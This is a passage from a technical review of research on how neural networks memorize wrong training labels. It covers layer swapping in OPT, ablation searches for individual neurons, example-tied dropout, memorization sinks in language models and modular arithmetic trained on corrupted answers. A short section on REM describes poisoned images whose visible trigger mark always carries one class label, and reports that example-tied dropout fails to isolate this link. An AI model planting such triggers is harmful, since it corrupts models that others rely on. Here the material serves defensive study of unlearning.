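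The number of layers that must be removed to undo a wrong label is a poor measure of how widely the memorization is spread. In the toy network, where all 12 layers contribute equally, seven layers must be removed if each adds 0.5, and ten if each adds 1. Dankers and Titov also replaced only neighboring layers, which can inflate the count. If layers 3 and 9 could each produce a wrong label without the other, the smallest block containing both would have seven layers, though only two of them mattered.

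To compare tasks, they computed a center of gravity, the average layer number weighted by importance. A layer's importance is the mean error over all the blocks that contain it. If all 12 layers were equally important, the center of gravity would be 6.5, and most of their values were slightly lower. Because the blocks overlap, every value is pulled toward the middle, so these small differences matter more than they seem to. A wrong label that depended only on layer 1 would have a center of gravity of about 4.3, and one that depended only on layer 12 would have one of about 8.7.

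The order of the tasks was similar across models and almost the same for swapping and retraining (rank correlation 0.97). Early layers mattered most for the language understanding tasks. For the other tasks, importance was spread more evenly across layers or shifted toward deeper ones.

### How mislabeled texts move between classes

Dankers and Titov then used centroid analysis to follow the mislabeled texts through the network. For each layer and each pair of classes, they drew a line through the centers of the two classes' representations and projected the texts onto it. The center of the true class is at 0 on this line and the center of the given class is at 1, so a mislabeled text has to move from near 0 to near 1.

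The average mislabeled text moved gradually toward the class given by its wrong label, starting in the first layers. The crossing is the first layer where mislabeled texts are on average closer to that class than to their true class. The classification onset is the first layer where the two classes no longer overlap.

On RTE, mislabeled texts moved from their true class to the class of their wrong label in early layers, and the classes separated only in late layers, while on TREC the order was reversed. When the first six layers of OPT were replaced with those from a copy fine-tuned on correct labels, the mislabeled texts stayed with their true class on every task. Replacing the last six layers had this effect on only a few tasks, because on the others the texts had already moved to the wrong class in earlier layers.

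Deeper layers mattered more on tasks where the model generalized better. Across all models and tasks, the rank correlation with a measure of generalization was 0.75 for the crossing and 0.56 for the center of gravity. This is probably because a model that generalizes well groups the texts by true class early, and later layers then have to move the mislabeled ones. A model that generalizes poorly has to memorize many correct labels too, so it may process clean and noisy texts similarly from the start. The probe results fit this explanation, since the probes had particular trouble telling clean from noisy texts on the language understanding tasks.

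This could also explain part of the contrast with image networks, which generalize well on CIFAR-10 and regroup mislabeled images late. But the correlation is based on 12 tasks that differ in many other ways. For example, most of the late-crossing tasks had more than two classes. When Dankers and Titov reduced those tasks to two classes, the crossing came 0.85 layers earlier on average, but a difference from the language understanding tasks remained.

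Like other measures of how examples are arranged, centroid analysis can miss small signals in early layers. Dankers and Titov use it to explain the swapping results, not to localize memorization.

### Larger models

Dankers and Titov repeated the swapping experiment on OPT-1.3B, which has 24 layers and more than ten times as many weights. Memorization was again gradual and the order of the tasks was similar, but the lowest layers mattered much less. When they replaced only a few layers, the middle ones had the largest effect. The finding that the first layers matter most may therefore apply only to small models.

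*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compared versions of GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on clean data with versions fine-tuned on data in which 20% to 40% of the answers were wrong. With 40% of sentiment labels flipped, test accuracy fell from 94% to 85% for Llama-2 and from 94% to 58% for Qwen2. Representations in the two versions of each model were similar in the first layers and generally differed more in later ones.

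This is weak evidence that the later layers memorize the wrong labels. The comparison used new texts with correct labels, so it doesn't show where the models store the wrong labels they were trained on. Also, even if fine-tuning changed every layer equally, the last layers could differ most because they receive the effects of all the earlier changes.

Wrong labels also differ from passages that a model recites word for word. Stoehr and colleagues (2024) found that the lower layers of GPT-Neo-125M were the most relevant to reciting such passages, and *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights.

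### Wrong sums and two-step questions

A network could memorize a wrong answer by storing it with the question and retrieving it without working it out. It could also compute the correct answer as usual and then alter it. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) tested which of these happens, using tasks whose intermediate steps are known. They trained small transformers from scratch instead of fine-tuning pretrained ones, so that the models could not already add before training.

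In one task, a four-layer model learned to add four-digit numbers from 40,000 examples, 5% of which had sums that were wrong in every digit. In the other task, an eight-layer model answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" It had to combine two facts from its training data: Adam's mentor is Drew, and Drew has a crush on Helen. Drew is the bridge entity, the intermediate result needed to reach the correct answer. In this task, 5% of the training answers were wrong.

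Both models memorized the wrong answers almost perfectly and still computed something close to the correct ones. Du and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies a model's output step directly to its intermediate representations, on the addition model. For wrong sums, the second-to-last layer gave the correct first digit about 50% of the time and the memorized one about 10%. After the last layer, these figures were about 0% and 100%. Liu and Lu likewise found the correct rule inside arithmetic networks trained on data in which 80% of the answers were wrong.

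The logit lens cannot show whether memorization depends on the correct computation, so Du and colleagues intervened on the bridge entity. They trained a linear probe to identify it from a layer's representations, removed the directions the probe used, and repeated this until the probe's accuracy fell below 10%. They then put the altered representations back into the model. Removing the bridge entity substantially reduced the probability of the memorized wrong answers, which would not be expected if the model looked them up directly from the question. The removal reduced the probability of correct answers to new questions even more.

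They compared this with removing a single direction, either a random one or the average bridge direction. A probe that distinguishes 20 people can use up to 20 directions, so three rounds could remove as many as 60 of the 256 dimensions. Some of the damage could therefore come from deleting more information of any kind. A fairer control would remove an equal number of random directions.

Other interventions support the same conclusion. Du and colleagues estimated which connections the model needs for each kind of answer, and found that memorized answers need most of the connections that correct answers need, plus others. They also disabled important attention heads, which carry information between words, by making each word attend only to itself. In the two-step task, this badly damaged correct reasoning but affected memorized answers less. They concluded that the model stores a memorized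 answer across many inputs and intermediate results, so losing one of them does not erase the answer.

The addition model gave a more mixed result. Disabling the heads that read the thousands digits hurt correct addition more than memorization, while disabling the heads that read the hundreds digits hurt memorization more. This makes sense because the first digit of a sum depends mainly on the thousands digits, while recognizing one particular sum among 40,000 also requires the other digits.

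Du and colleagues also compared neurons in the addition model before and after it memorized the wrong sums. One neuron responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000, and it kept this general pattern throughout training. But for 3536 + 4028, which was mislabeled as 6108 instead of 7564, its activation fell from 2.07 to 0.18. The researchers call such exceptions to a neuron's usual pattern "outlier heuristics."

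To test whether these exceptions cause the wrong answers, the researchers replaced the MLP activations of one layer at a time with those from the earlier version. In the higher layers, this sharply reduced memorization but hardly affected correct addition on new problems. In the lower layers, even activations from a different problem did little damage. The memorized answers therefore seem to depend on the ordinary computation, which mostly works without the changes that produce them.

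When Du and colleagues trained the larger Qwen2.5-0.5B from random weights on the addition task, they again found the correct answer in early layers and the memorized one in later layers. They did not repeat the interventions on that model, and none of their experiments used more than 10% wrong answers. They also did not test whether a pretrained model builds its memorized labels on skills it already has.

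## Ablating neurons and confining memorization to chosen ones

After testing whole layers, Maini and colleagues looked for the individual neurons behind each wrong label and concluded that a wrong label usually depends on about five neurons scattered through the network. They then designed a training method that confines memorization to neurons chosen in advance. The second result is stronger, because the neuron counts have a simpler explanation.

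### Searching for the neurons behind one prediction

The search takes a trained network and one training image, and switches off neurons until the network stops predicting the image's given label:

1. Add random noise to the image five times and average the network's five outputs.
2. Compute the loss on this image, and the average loss on a random batch of training images.
3. Use gradients to choose the neuron whose removal should raise the loss on the image while preserving the average loss.
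4. Set that neuron's or channel's activation to zero.
5. Repeat with the altered network until the prediction changes, and count the ablations.

In step 3, the search picks the neuron with the largest gradient of

loss on the image − average loss on the training data

Suppose removing neuron A would raise the loss on the image by 0.9 and the average loss by 0.1, while removing neuron B would raise them by 1.5 and 1.2. The differences are 0.8 and 0.3, so the search picks A. If it didn't subtract the average loss, it would pick B, and it could change the prediction just by making the network worse overall.

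Averaging over noisy copies of an image makes the gradient search less likely to find neurons that matter only for one exact set of pixel values. Without the noise, the search could exploit the same weakness that lets tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image make a network misclassify it. Maini and colleagues also averaged each image's count over 30 random training runs.

The count is an upper limit on the number of neurons that must be switched off, because the search picks one neuron at a time and can miss a smaller set that works only in combination. Gradients also predict the effect of small changes, whereas switching off a neuron can be a large change. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses a related score that multiplies each weight by its gradient, which favors weights that are both large and influential. It then scores each neuron by averaging its highest weight scores.

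### Five ablations for a wrong label, sixteen for a right one

Maini and colleagues ran the search on 1,000 clean and 1,000 noisy images, using a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong. Changing the prediction took an average of 5.1 ablations for a noisy image and 15.7 for a clean one. Over 90% of the noisy images needed fewer than ten.

The chosen neurons were spread over several layers, and these layers were similar for mislabeled and correctly labeled images, so this search found no layers specific to wrong labels. Changing the prediction on a mislabeled image did less damage than changing it on a correctly labeled one, with accuracy on the rest of the training set 10% higher on average after the ablations.

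The count can also help find labeling errors. It ranked a randomly chosen mislabeled image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correctly labeled one 89% of the time (an AUC of 0.89), where guessing would give 50%. An existing method based on how late the network learns an image scored 0.87, and another based on how soon the network forgets an image when training continues without it scored 0.93.

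### Small margins as a rival explanation

The number of ablations depends on both how much each one lowers the margin and how large the margin was to begin with, so these counts don't show that five neurons store the wrong label. If each ablation lowers the margin by 0.4, a margin of 2 is gone after 5 ablations and a margin of 6 after 15. This example gives almost exactly the counts that Maini and colleagues found, with no difference in how the network stores the two labels.

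The label can even depend on many more neurons than the search removes. Suppose that 100 neurons each add 0.4 to the margin of the given label, and the rest of the network works against it:

| | Noisy image | Clean image |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons supporting the given label | 100 | 100 |
| Their total contribution | +40 | +40 |
| Contribution of the rest of the network | −38 | −34 |
| Margin | 2 | 6 |
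| Ablations that bring the margin to zero | 5 | 15 |

All 100 neurons contribute equally to the wrong label, and removing any five would have the same effect. It would therefore be a mistake to say that the label is located in the five neurons the search happened to remove.

Maini and colleagues did not report margins, but there are reasons to expect smaller ones for mislabeled images. Their networks learned most of the wrong labels in the last 20 of 50 epochs, which left little time for those margins to grow. A mislabeled image's true class is also likely to score high, which narrows the margin. In networks trained on correct labels, Baldock and colleagues found smaller margins for test images whose predictions settle late. The detection result also fits this explanation, since the count did about as well as learning time, which requires no search for neurons.

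The damage to other images may be lower partly because fewer neurons were ablated, about 5 in one case compared with 16 in the other. If every ablation lowered accuracy by one percentage point, whichever image it was for, the difference would be 15.7 − 5.1 = 10.6 points, close to the reported difference.

The two groups could still differ in how the network stores them. A correctly labeled cat image shares most of its supporting features with other cat images, so removing those features raises the average loss, which the search is designed to avoid. A wrong label has no such support from other images, and the network may store it in a few neurons that other images hardly need. The search would also give low counts in that case.

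### Controls that could decide

The most direct control would compare clean and noisy images with the same margin. If the noisy images still needed only a third as many ablations as the clean ones, small margins could not explain the difference. A second control would switch off neurons at random. If noisy predictions again changed about three times as soon as clean ones, they would be fragile in general, and the neurons that the search finds would have no special role. A fair comparison of side effects would remove the same number of neurons for both groups. Maini and colleagues reported none of these controls, and no later study appears to have matched the margins.

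In the closest experiment with random neurons, which predates the search, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) switched off neurons in random order and measured accuracy on the training set as they went (*On the importance of single directions for generalization*). Networks trained on partly or fully shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on correct labels. The same happened when Morcos and colleagues left every neuron on and added random noise to all the activations.

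Memorized labels thus seem fragile under many kinds of disturbance, as expected if their margins are small. But this experiment compared whole networks, so it can't show that noisy images are more fragile than clean ones within the same network. The effect also appears without wrong labels. Among 200 networks trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, the five that generalized worst were more sensitive to ablation than the five that generalized best.

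In a language-model experiment, the chosen neurons outperformed a random control. In *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on puzzles that it could answer by reasoning or by recall. One prompt says that Rose and Vicky are both eagles and that Rose is crimson, then asks for Vicky's color. The prompt implies crimson, but the training data always paired Vicky with one other color, such as red.

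Huang and colleagues then shifted the activations of the neurons most strongly associated with reasoning or recall. This turned 83.7% of recalled answers into reasoned ones. Applying shifts of the same size to random neurons did so for only 8.4%, and 86.8% of the answers stayed memorized. (These figures come from their results table. Their text mistakenly gives 8.4% as the share that stayed memorized.)

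The chosen neurons clearly mattered in this experiment, but the intervention mostly involved 5% to 10% of all neurons, far more than five. The model had also seen each name with its color many times, so the association it learned had many supporting examples, unlike a random wrong label.

*FairDropout* (Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2025) repeated Maini's search on a larger network, ResNet-50, trained to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1% of the training photographs show blond men. The search took considerably fewer ablations for 100 photographs from this group than for 100 others, and the ablations did less harm to the group with the lowest training accuracy. Like the original, this comparison did not control for margins, which are probably small for such a rare group.

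Nanfack and Belilovsky also switched off the neurons found for each blond man in turn and measured accuracy on the worst-performing group of test photographs. Accuracy rose in about 75% of cases, so the neurons selected for one photograph also affected many others.

Other studies of memorized content also suggest that individual neurons may not correspond neatly to individual examples. According to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), Chang and colleagues found in a 2024 benchmark that removing the neurons behind one memorized text often affects other memorized texts. *Finding NeMo* (2024) looked for such neurons in diffusion models, which generate images from text prompts and sometimes reproduce a training image. Two neurons in one layer were responsible for a template that appeared with several prompts about iPhone cases, whereas the most strongly memorized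 prompts depended on many neurons in various layers.

*Finding DoRI* (2025) called the localization of memorized images an illusion. Using specially constructed inputs, it made a diffusion model produce the same memorized image through very different activation patterns, in every type of layer examined. Switching off the neurons that one prompt uses may therefore not prevent other inputs from producing the image. The equivalent test for a wrong label would be to repeat the neuron search on altered versions of the mislabeled photograph and check whether it finds the same neurons.

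### Example-tied dropout

Ordinary dropout switches off a new random set of neurons at each training step. Maini and colleagues introduced example-tied dropout, in which the set depends on the training example. In each layer, a fixed share of the neurons, called generalization neurons, is always active. The rest are memorization neurons. Each training image gets a fixed random subset of them, which is active only when the network trains on that image. At test time, all the memorization neurons are off.

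An image usually shares each of its neurons with other images, and only the combination is specific to it. Suppose that a layer has 100 channels, of which 30 are always active and the other 70 are used for memorization. If each image is assigned 14 of those 70, each memorization channel is active for one image in five, or about 10,000 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

Maini and colleagues added example-tied dropout after every layer of a ResNet-9 and trained it with 10% of the labels wrong. The table compares accuracy before and after they switched off the memorization neurons. Mislabeled images are scored against their wrong labels.

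| | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images, before | 99.3% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Noisy images, after | 3.1% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Clean images, before | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Clean images, after | 90.8% | 99.2% | 95.8% |
| Test images, before | 79.3% | 99.0% | 89.5% |
| Test images, after | 82.7% | 99.3% | 89.6% |

Accuracy on the mislabeled images fell almost to what a network with no memory of the wrong labels would get by chance. That level is roughly one-ninth of the test error rate, or about 1.9% on CIFAR-10, 0.1% on MNIST and 1.2% on SVHN.

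The shared neurons could still hold weaker traces of the wrong labels that rarely change a prediction. Measuring the margins of the mislabeled images would detect these traces better than measuring accuracy.

The clean images that the network stopped classifying correctly were mostly ambiguous, wrongly labeled in the original dataset, or unusual enough that the network had to memorize them. This agrees with Feldman and Zhang's finding that networks memorize atypical images as well as mislabeled ones. Dropping the memorization neurons removes what is specific to individual images, whether their labels are right or wrong. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean training images fell by 9.1 points, or about 4,100 of 45,000 images, nearly as many as the 4,800 wrong labels that the network stopped predicting.

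Changing the share of generalization neurons trades one loss against the other. With 20% as the setting for each image's memorization neurons, the CIFAR-10 results were:

| Share of neurons always active | Clean images | Noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86.9% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 88.2% | 3.0% |
| 30% | 90.8% | 3.1% |
| 40% | 91.7% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 93.6% | 4.7% |
| 60% | 95.0% | 6.9% |

Limiting the network in other ways did not prevent memorization. With ordinary dropout at a comparable setting, the network still fitted 99.5% of the noisy images, and a sparse network that kept 40% of its weights fitted 99.8%. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues had suggested that ordinary dropout fails because a network with enough capacity can copy the memorized information into several neurons, so that some copies survive whichever neurons are off. Example-tied dropout removes all the memorization neurons together,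 which leaves no copies among them.

### Why wrong labels collect in the memorization neurons

The shared neurons also receive gradients from noisy images, so the design does not by itself prevent them from memorizing. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) propose an explanation based on how examples interact during training. Features that help with many examples get stronger at nearly every step. What the network learns about a single example gets little reinforcement, and training steps on other examples partly undo it. Fewer examples interfere in the memorization neurons, so this information can build up there.

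Once an image's memorization neurons have made its wrong label probable, the shared neurons also learn little from that image, even though they could not predict its label on their own. This is because an image that the network already fits produces only a small gradient.

Example-tied dropout therefore shows that one can confine memorization by design, but not that ordinary training confines it. An ordinary network reserves no neurons for individual examples, so nothing protects what it learns about one image in some neurons more than in others. Although the neuron search and example-tied dropout appeared in the same paper, the success of the dropout method is not evidence for the search's findings, because the method could work equally well if ordinary networks spread every wrong label over hundreds of neurons.

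### Errors with a pattern

Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, tested example-tied dropout on three kinds of corrupted data. The first had random wrong labels. In the second, some images from two classes had swapped labels. In the third, images with a visible mark (a poison trigger) always had the label of one particular class.

Example-tied dropout worked on the less regular errors but failed on the trigger. Many training images pair the mark with its label, so the network learns the link in the shared neurons, like any other useful feature. The method therefore separates what is specific to an image from what many images share, which lets it isolate random wrong labels but possibly not systematic labeling errors.

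Schoepf and colleagues also compared example-tied dropout with ordinary training, which the original results don't do. The original table shows the same network before and after switching off neurons, so the rise in test accuracy from 79.3% to 82.7% is not a gain over ordinary training. Averaged over the three kinds of error, with 1,000 corrupted CIFAR-10 images each, example-tied dropout raised accuracy on the true labels of those images from 35.3% to 57.0% but lowered accuracy on test images from 89.9% to 88.0%. The method also clearly outperformed a smaller network trained in the ordinary way, so its benefit doesn't come only from using fewer neurons at test time.

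REM creates memorization neurons after ordinary training. It adds new, randomly initialized channels to the network and trains the original part to stop predicting the labels of known corrupted examples. It then trains the enlarged network on all the data, assigning the same set of new channels to every known corrupted example so that the network relearns the errors there. Finally, it deletes the new channels.

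In a test with the trigger, Schoepf and colleagues knew only half of the corrupted examples. Over five epochs, the accuracy of the network's original part on the wrong labels fell from 99.0% to about 10%, the level of guessing, while the network with the added channels still predicted them. Averaged over all three kinds of error and different shares of known examples, REM reached 81.2% on the true labels of corrupted images and 90.5% on test images. Evidently, the part of a network that stores wrong labels can change after the network has learned them.

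Nanfack and Belilovsky applied example-tied dropout to the celebrity photographs, where the labels are correct but the network relies too much on gender. They placed the dropout after the third block of a ResNet-50 and kept 20% of neurons always active. Accuracy on the worst-performing group was about 45% with the memorization neurons on and about 80% with them off.

### Memorization sinks in language models

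Ghosal and colleagues adapted the method to language models, which can learn to recite passages repeated in their training text. They first tried to remove such passages from a small model after ordinary training. They trained the model on 20,000 short stories and another 100 that appeared 128 times each, either unaltered or with strings of random tokens attached. They then searched for the neurons responsible for reciting the repeated text and switched them off.

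One of their two search methods was highly effective for the random strings and did little damage to the model. Both methods did more damage when they removed plain stories. Ghosal and colleagues argue that the model memorizes natural text partly with the same features it uses for language in general, and they prove, for a simplified linear model, that gradient descent does not reach a solution that separates the two. They consider the random strings more similar to wrong labels, so searching for neurons after training may work better for random wrong labels than for natural text.

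Their first attempt at confinement used stricter rules than example-tied dropout. Repeated stories could change only the memorization neurons, and all other text could change only the general ones. The general neurons therefore learned nothing from the repeated stories, which made the model worse at predicting new text. The general neurons also came to depend on the memorization neurons, which were active throughout training, so removing the memorization neurons made the model worse. Example-tied dropout avoids this dependence because each memorization neuron is off for most examples.

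The final method, called memorization sinks, gives each passage an identification number that determines which memorization neurons are active. In the small model, 70% of the neurons in the MLP layers were always active, and each passage used 30% of the remaining ones. With the memorization neurons turned off, the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from near zero to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorized them. So the shared neurons still held part of the memorized text, and the separation was less complete than the accuracies for wrong image labels suggest.

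Ghosal and colleagues found similar results in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, trained on 1 and 2 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Switching off the memorization neurons closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and on new ones. The models also predicted new stories at least as well as models that had seen each story only once, so they still benefited from the repetition.

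The method depends on recognizing when a passage repeats. In the small model, it still worked when up to 10% of the repeats had the wrong identification number, but it isolated memorization less well at 50%. It also worked less well when each passage used 70% of the memorization neurons, probably because too many other passages then changed the same neurons.

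## Networks that learn modular arithmetic from corrupted answers

Nobody knows exactly how an image network recognizes a cat, so it is hard to tell whether a neuron helps with cats in general or with one mislabeled photograph. The distinction is easier to draw in modular addition because researchers know a formula that networks use to solve it. They can measure how much of each neuron's weights follows that formula.

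Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 5, for example, 3 + 4 = 2, because 7 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. With a modulus of *p* there are *p*² possible sums, and a network trains on some of them and has to predict the rest. Each number is a separate on/off input, so the inputs don't show that 3 lies next to 4. A network that gets nearly all unseen sums right has almost certainly found the rule, whereas an image network can classify a new photograph correctly because the photograph resembles one in the training set.

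### A neuron made of three waves

The networks in these experiments have one hidden layer. For inputs *a* and *b*, the score of a possible answer *q* is

score(*q*) = sum over all neurons of *w*(*q*) × φ(*u*(*a*) + *v*(*b*))

Each neuron has three lists of *p* weights: *u* for the first number, *v* for the second and *w* for the answer. The activation function φ is either the square or ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

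Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gave a set of weights that solves the task when φ is the square. In each neuron, all three lists are cosine waves with the same frequency *k*:

*u*(*a*) = cos(2π*ka*/*p* + α)

*v*(*b*) = cos(2π*kb*/*p* + β)

*w*(*q*) = cos(2π*kq*/*p* + α + β)

The phases α and β shift the input waves, and the phase of the output wave is their sum. Multiplying out the neuron's contribution gives

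½ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *q*)/*p*) + terms that still contain α or β

The remaining terms average out over many neurons with random phases. The term without phases is largest when *q* is the correct answer.

The sum 3 + 4 modulo 5 shows why the network needs many neurons. Take one neuron with *k* = 1 and both phases at zero. Its input weights are *u*(3) = −0.81 and *v*(4) = 0.31, which add up to −0.5, and the square is 0.25. The output weights for the answers 0 to 4 are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, so this neuron gives its highest score to 0 and one of its lowest to the correct answer, 2. Averaging over all phases corrects this, and adding the second frequency makes the correct answer stand out clearly:

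| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from frequency 1 | −0.40 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.15 | −0.40 |
| Average score from frequency 2 | 0.15 | −0.40 | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.15 |
| Sum | −0.25 | −0.25 | 1.00 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Trained networks come close to this solution. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) gave a reason in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*. They proved that if a network with square activations and at least 4(*p* − 1) neurons has the largest margin possible for the size of its weights, each neuron uses a single frequency and every frequency appears in at least one neuron. They also constructed a network that adds correctly without single-frequency neurons, though with a smaller margin. A neuron with no clear frequency is therefore not necessarily memorizing examples, and testing whether it is requires intervening on the network.

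### Pruning neurons by frequency

In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a network of 500 neurons with square activations on half of all sums modulo 97, about 4,700 examples, after replacing 35% of the answers with random numbers. Without any regularization, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy on unseen sums and also memorized nearly all the wrong answers.

They then sorted the neurons by how concentrated their frequencies were. A Fourier transform splits a list of weights into waves of different frequencies. If *s* is each frequency's share of the total squared magnitude, the measure (called the inverse participation ratio, or IPR) is

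IPR = sum of *s*² over all frequencies

A list with a single frequency scores 1. Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.82, and an even spread over 97 components gives about 0.01. Doshi and colleagues averaged the values for *u*, *v* and *w*, and found that the neurons fell into two groups, one with high scores and one with low scores. Removing the neurons one at a time had opposite effects depending on where they started:

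| Neurons removed first | Accuracy on wrong given answers | Accuracy on clean training sums | Accuracy on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest IPR | Falls steadily | Stays high | Stays high |
| Highest IPR | Stays high | Declines | Declines |

This is stronger evidence than an ablation count alone, because each group of neurons mattered for one kind of answer and not for the other. The separation was not perfect, since the low-IPR neurons also helped cancel the leftover terms in the formula. This cancellation affected the loss on unseen sums but hardly changed which answer scored highest. For a mislabeled sum, the scores peaked at both the given answer and the true answer. The network was still computing the rule for the examples it had memorized, but the wrong answer scored higher than the true one.

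### Filtering each neuron's weights

In 2026, Liu and Lu tested whether a network still learns the rule when most of its training answers are wrong. They trained ReLU networks with 17 to 4,097 neurons for 200,000 epochs on half of the 12,769 sums modulo 113. At the highest noise level, about 5,100 of the training answers (80%) were wrong and about 1,300 were correct.

The rule is still detectable in such data because the wrong answers are spread evenly over 112 values. A training sum has its true answer with probability 0.2 and any particular wrong answer with probability 0.8/112 ≈ 0.007, so the true answer is 28 times as likely as any single wrong one.

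Heavy noise nevertheless ruined the networks' predictions on unseen sums. To find out whether they had learned the rule anyway, Liu and Lu separated the frequencies inside each neuron, a method they call frequency filtration:

1. Find the strongest frequency in the neuron's output weights *w*.
2. Keep only this frequency in *u*, *v* and *w*. This is the neuron's dominant part.
3. Collect all the other frequencies in a residual part.
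4. Build one network from the dominant parts of all neurons and another from the residual parts, and test them separately.

Even when 80% of the training answers were wrong, the network of dominant parts reached near-perfect accuracy on unseen sums. The residual network mostly retained the wrong answers and generalized poorly. The trained network had evidently learned the rule, but the memorized answers obscured it in the output.

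The filter supplies only part of the rule. It forces every neuron into the wave shape of the known solution, but that solution also requires the waves' phases to add up, and the filter takes the phases from the trained network. In Liu and Lu's networks, the phases approximately added up, though less exactly at higher noise levels.

A control experiment by Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, addresses the objection more directly. Swaroop trained ReLU networks of 256 neurons on 30% of the sums modulo 97. For each neuron, Swaroop kept only the dominant frequency and the three phases, and built new weights from ideal waves, all with the same amplitude. The input waves were square, because the input weights of ReLU networks look more like square waves than cosines. Accuracy on unseen sums, averaged over 15 runs, rose sharply:

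| Wrong training answers | Trained network | Rebuilt network |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55.2% | 99.5% |
| 20% | 5.2% | 98.5% |
| 30% | 0.4% | 95.8% |

The same procedure applied to random weights gave an accuracy of about 1/97, which is chance, so the rule must have come from the trained weights. When 30% of the training answers were wrong, rebuilding the networks just after they had fitted their training data gave 67.6% accuracy, so much of the rule was already in the weights by then.

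Liu and Lu also replaced ReLU after training with either the square function or a reversed ReLU that responds only to negative inputs. Either change preserved or improved accuracy on unseen sums, but the network reproduced fewer of the wrong answers it was trained on. Applying the rule seems to depend mainly on the size of a neuron's input, which these functions all respond to, while recalling memorized answers seems to depend more on the input's sign.

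The filter splits the network into two parts whose outputs don't add up to the original's, because ReLU is not additive. If the dominant part of a neuron's input is 1 and the residual part is −3, the neuron outputs 0, but the two parts passed through ReLU separately give 1 and 0, which sum to 1. The residual network's accuracy is therefore only a rough guide to how much the residual frequencies contribute in the original network.

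### Choosing whole neurons instead

Frequency filtration works only if the experimenter knows what the rule looks like in the weights. Liu and Lu therefore tried to separate the rule from the wrong answers by selecting whole neurons, which needs less prior knowledge. They ranked the neurons either by the IPR of their output weights or by a new measure, neuron strength:

strength = largest |*w*| × φ(largest |*u*| + largest |*v*|)

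This estimates the most that a neuron could contribute to the margin, and it doesn't assume that the weights are periodic. The selection then runs from both ends of the ranking:

1. Keep only the top neuron, then the top two, and so on up to the whole network, and measure each version's accuracy on a separate set of correct sums.
2. Choose the version with the highest accuracy as the generalization group.
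3. Start again from the bottom of the ranking, adding neurons until this group's accuracy on the wrong given answers reaches a chosen threshold. These neurons form the memorization group.

In wide enough networks, the two groups did not overlap, so their shares of all neurons, γᴳ and γᴿ, satisfied γᴳ + γᴿ ≤ 1. With more noise, fewer neurons had a high inverse participation ratio (IPR) or high strength, and the generalization group that worked best was smaller.

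Selecting neurons improved accuracy on unseen sums, especially with little noise, but much less than filtering the whole network did. The selection procedure had this smaller effect even though it used correct answers to pick the best cutoff and could always keep the full network. Filtering the selected neurons improved accuracy further, but accuracy remained well below that from filtering all the neurons. The discarded neurons must therefore have held a useful part of the rule.

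A simplified example shows why filtering can succeed where selection fails. Suppose each of 100 neurons adds 1 to the true answer's score through its dominant frequency and 1.2 to the wrong answer's score through its other frequencies.

| | True answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 neurons | 100 | 120 |
| Any 50 neurons | 50 | 60 |
| Dominant frequencies of all 100 neurons | 100 | 0 |

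Removing neurons never changes the prediction here, because every neuron carries the rule's answer and the wrong answer in the same proportion. In real networks the proportions vary, so choosing which neurons to remove helps to some extent. The rule and the wrong answers can therefore be separable within the weights and still share the same neurons. In that case, a method that switches off whole neurons, like Maini and colleagues' search, cannot separate them.

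The lack of overlap between the two groups is compatible with this. It shows that the weakest neurons can reproduce the wrong answers on their own, but the stronger neurons may also store copies of them.

### Why the two studies differ

Doshi and colleagues found separate neurons for the rule and the wrong answers, while Liu and Lu found the two entangled. The results differ partly because the studies tested the neurons differently. Doshi and colleagues pruned a network that already answered nearly all unseen sums correctly, so they only had to remove neurons without harming the rule. Liu and Lu's test was harder because the remaining neurons had to restore a rule that the full network no longer expressed.

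| | Doshi and colleagues | Liu and Lu |
|---|---|---|
| Modulus | 97 | 113 |
| Activation | Square | ReLU |
| Loss | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
| Wrong training answers | 35% in the pruning test | Up to 80% |
| Weight decay (AdamW) | None in the main pruning test | 0.1 by default |
| Neurons | 500 | 17 to 4,097 |

The noise level is the best-supported explanation for the rest. Liu and Lu varied it while keeping the type of network the same, and selection worked better with less noise. Swaroop likewise found fewer neurons with a clear frequency as noise increased.

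The activation function probably matters too, but it can't be the whole explanation. Frequency filtration also improved Liu and Lu's networks with square activations, which Doshi and colleagues used as well. It raised accuracy past a limit that widening the networks had not overcome. So even with square activations, neurons that carry the rule can also contain frequencies that interfere with it.

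Regularization clearly affects whether a network memorizes at all. In Doshi and colleagues' experiments, raising the weight decay turned low-IPR neurons into high-IPR ones, until the network predicted the true answers even for mislabeled training sums. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, found a similar progression in networks of 2,000 neurons with a smooth relative of ReLU, trained with 10% noise:

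| Weight decay (Adam) | Wrong given answers | Unseen sums |
|---|---|---|
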